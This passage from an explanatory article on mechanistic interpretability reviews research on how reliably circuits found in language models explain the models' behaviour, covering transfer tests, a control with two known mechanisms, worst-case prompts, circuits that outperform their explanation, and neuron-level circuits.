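The circuits did not transfer perfectly, however. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found with more common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger. When they repeated the main analyses with subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

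These results are evidence against calling any single circuit *the* circuit for copying, but they don't show that the models contain several independent copying mechanisms. Heads that find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed it were concentrated in the shared core, so the most important components were fairly stable across circuits. Removing any one of the 75 circuits also reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%, which would be surprising if a separate mechanism could do the same job.

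### A control with two real mechanisms

Perhaps the transfer tests would have found no difference even if the models had used separate mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt told the model which rule to follow:

- Find the earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it.
- Ignore the rest of the prompt and give the answer that a memorized table pairs with that token.

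Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing all attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while removing the MLPs after the first layer did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules depended on different components.

| Comparison | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
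|---|---|---|
| Share of combined connections in common | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy when exchanged | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Circuits for different rules would overlap by about 14% because of their size alone. The accuracy of 57.7% is also close to chance, which is 50% because the score compares only the two rules' answers. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other.

The method can thus detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these. Real models may contain mechanisms that share many heads and MLPs, which would be harder to tell apart. Each circuit also included a connection at all token positions or at none, so the tests could miss mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions.

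### Prompts on which a circuit fails

Even a stable circuit may fail on particular prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts in every combination and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. They also ran a version with matched replacements, which for the recipient task had the same place and object as the original.

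| Circuit | Any replacement: average | Any replacement: worst | Matched: average | Matched: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With unrestricted replacements, the circuit for naming the recipient failed on sentences such as "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The full model continued with "Erica", but the circuit often scored "them" higher. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing the place and object is fair because the proposed algorithm uses neither. But replacement values that carry information about a different scene could disrupt the circuit even if it contains all the right heads.

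The matched results are better evidence of a gap in the explanation. In all ten worst cases, the circuit gave the giver's name instead of the recipient's. Eight of the sentences involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which fits the suggestion that heads outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. All ten used the phrase "had a lot of fun at", so the wording may also matter. Zhang and colleagues later found another effect of the object when they extended the circuit to reproduce the model's errors.

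Such failures are rare. With matched replacements, the divergence was below 2.49 for 99% of the pairs, and the worst value was 8.83. The remaining 1% still matters for guaranteeing how a model will behave.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top answer was an acceptable year even in its ten worst cases. With unrestricted replacements, the largest gaps occurred when the starting year was late in the century, such as 1694, and the replacement year was 1601 or similar. Few answers are right for 1694 and almost all are right for 1601, so replacement values should do the most harm in these cases.

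### Prompts on which it succeeds too well

A circuit can also do better than its explanation predicts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated the recipient's name, as Wang and colleagues had, by adding a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. The three-step algorithm would then discard both names. In a third set of prompts, the recipient's name appeared three times.

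| Prompts | Full model | 26-head circuit | Ratio | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient named once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – |
| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 (77%) |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 (79%) |

The full model's preference for the right name weakened as the recipient's name appeared more often, but the circuit's stayed strong. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. The keep test leaves the duplicate token heads running at the second "John" but overwrites them at the second "Mary", so the later heads receive a signal that John's name is repeated but none that Mary's is. This removes the information that makes these prompts difficult.

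The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated mentions of John and Mary. In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to John, which makes the later heads attend less to his name.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 additional connections from the repeated mentions of Mary. With these connections, the circuit's preference weakened along with the model's. The list of heads therefore generalized well, but the original account of how they choose between names did not. One previous token head, 2.2, tends to favour whichever name comes first, which may partly explain how the model chooses when both names are repeated.

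Without the full model's results, a researcher could easily have mistaken the circuit's success on the new prompts for evidence that the three-step algorithm was right. A circuit supports an account of the model only if it also becomes less certain, or makes mistakes, on the same prompts as the model.

### Circuits as useful approximations

An imperfect circuit can still be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control a system. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. By this standard, the greater-than circuit is a good approximation for the sentences researchers have tested it on.

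The approximation is most useful when researchers state how often it is likely to be wrong. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts are needed to estimate this. For example, a researcher could test 1,049 independently chosen prompts and find the gap that 99.5% of them stay below. There is then a 95% chance that at least 99% of all prompts from the same source stay below it. The result doesn't limit the gap on the remaining 1% or apply to other kinds of prompts.

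Prediction and control also need different evidence. A circuit that reaches the right answers by a different mechanism from the intact model's could still be used to predict answers to a fixed set of questions, but changing the model's behaviour by editing a few components requires that the intact model rely on them. The pruned pronoun circuits might be adequate for prediction, but some of their nodes do different jobs in the intact model, so the nodes would be poor targets for editing.

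### Heads or neurons

The choice of component also limits how precisely a circuit can locate a behaviour. A head may carry several signals, and including it in a circuit includes all of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* therefore favours explaining circuits in terms of individual neurons and single channels within attention heads.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues for using individual neurons to study circuits in ordinary models. Many researchers had considered neurons too hard to interpret and used sparse autoencoders instead. The paper compares the two approaches in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents".

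Earlier comparisons defined neurons as the numbers in an MLP's final output. Defining them as the numbers in the expanded vector inside the MLP made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately, which encourages the model to give them separate roles.

With a better ranking of the neurons, about 200 were enough for almost complete recovery, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. These neuron circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. They also avoid the autoencoders' approximation error, which leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

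The removal result makes it less likely that the high recovery comes only from cancelling errors. The ranking method also scores neurons by their estimated effects instead of tuning the whole set to maximize recovery. Still, the commenter who proposed removing random subsets suspected, but had not checked, that cancelling errors might affect recent work on neurons too. Smaller units allow more precise explanations, but a search over them has many more combinations to choose from.

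An explanation based on neurons still needs heads. The candidates in this comparison were MLP neurons, so attention apparently kept running and could carry information about the subject to the position where the model chooses the verb. Neurons can add a clearer account of the intermediate steps. In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as getting from the city to its state, and altering them changed the answer. Because this tests a particular step, it is more direct evidence about what the components compute than a recovery score.
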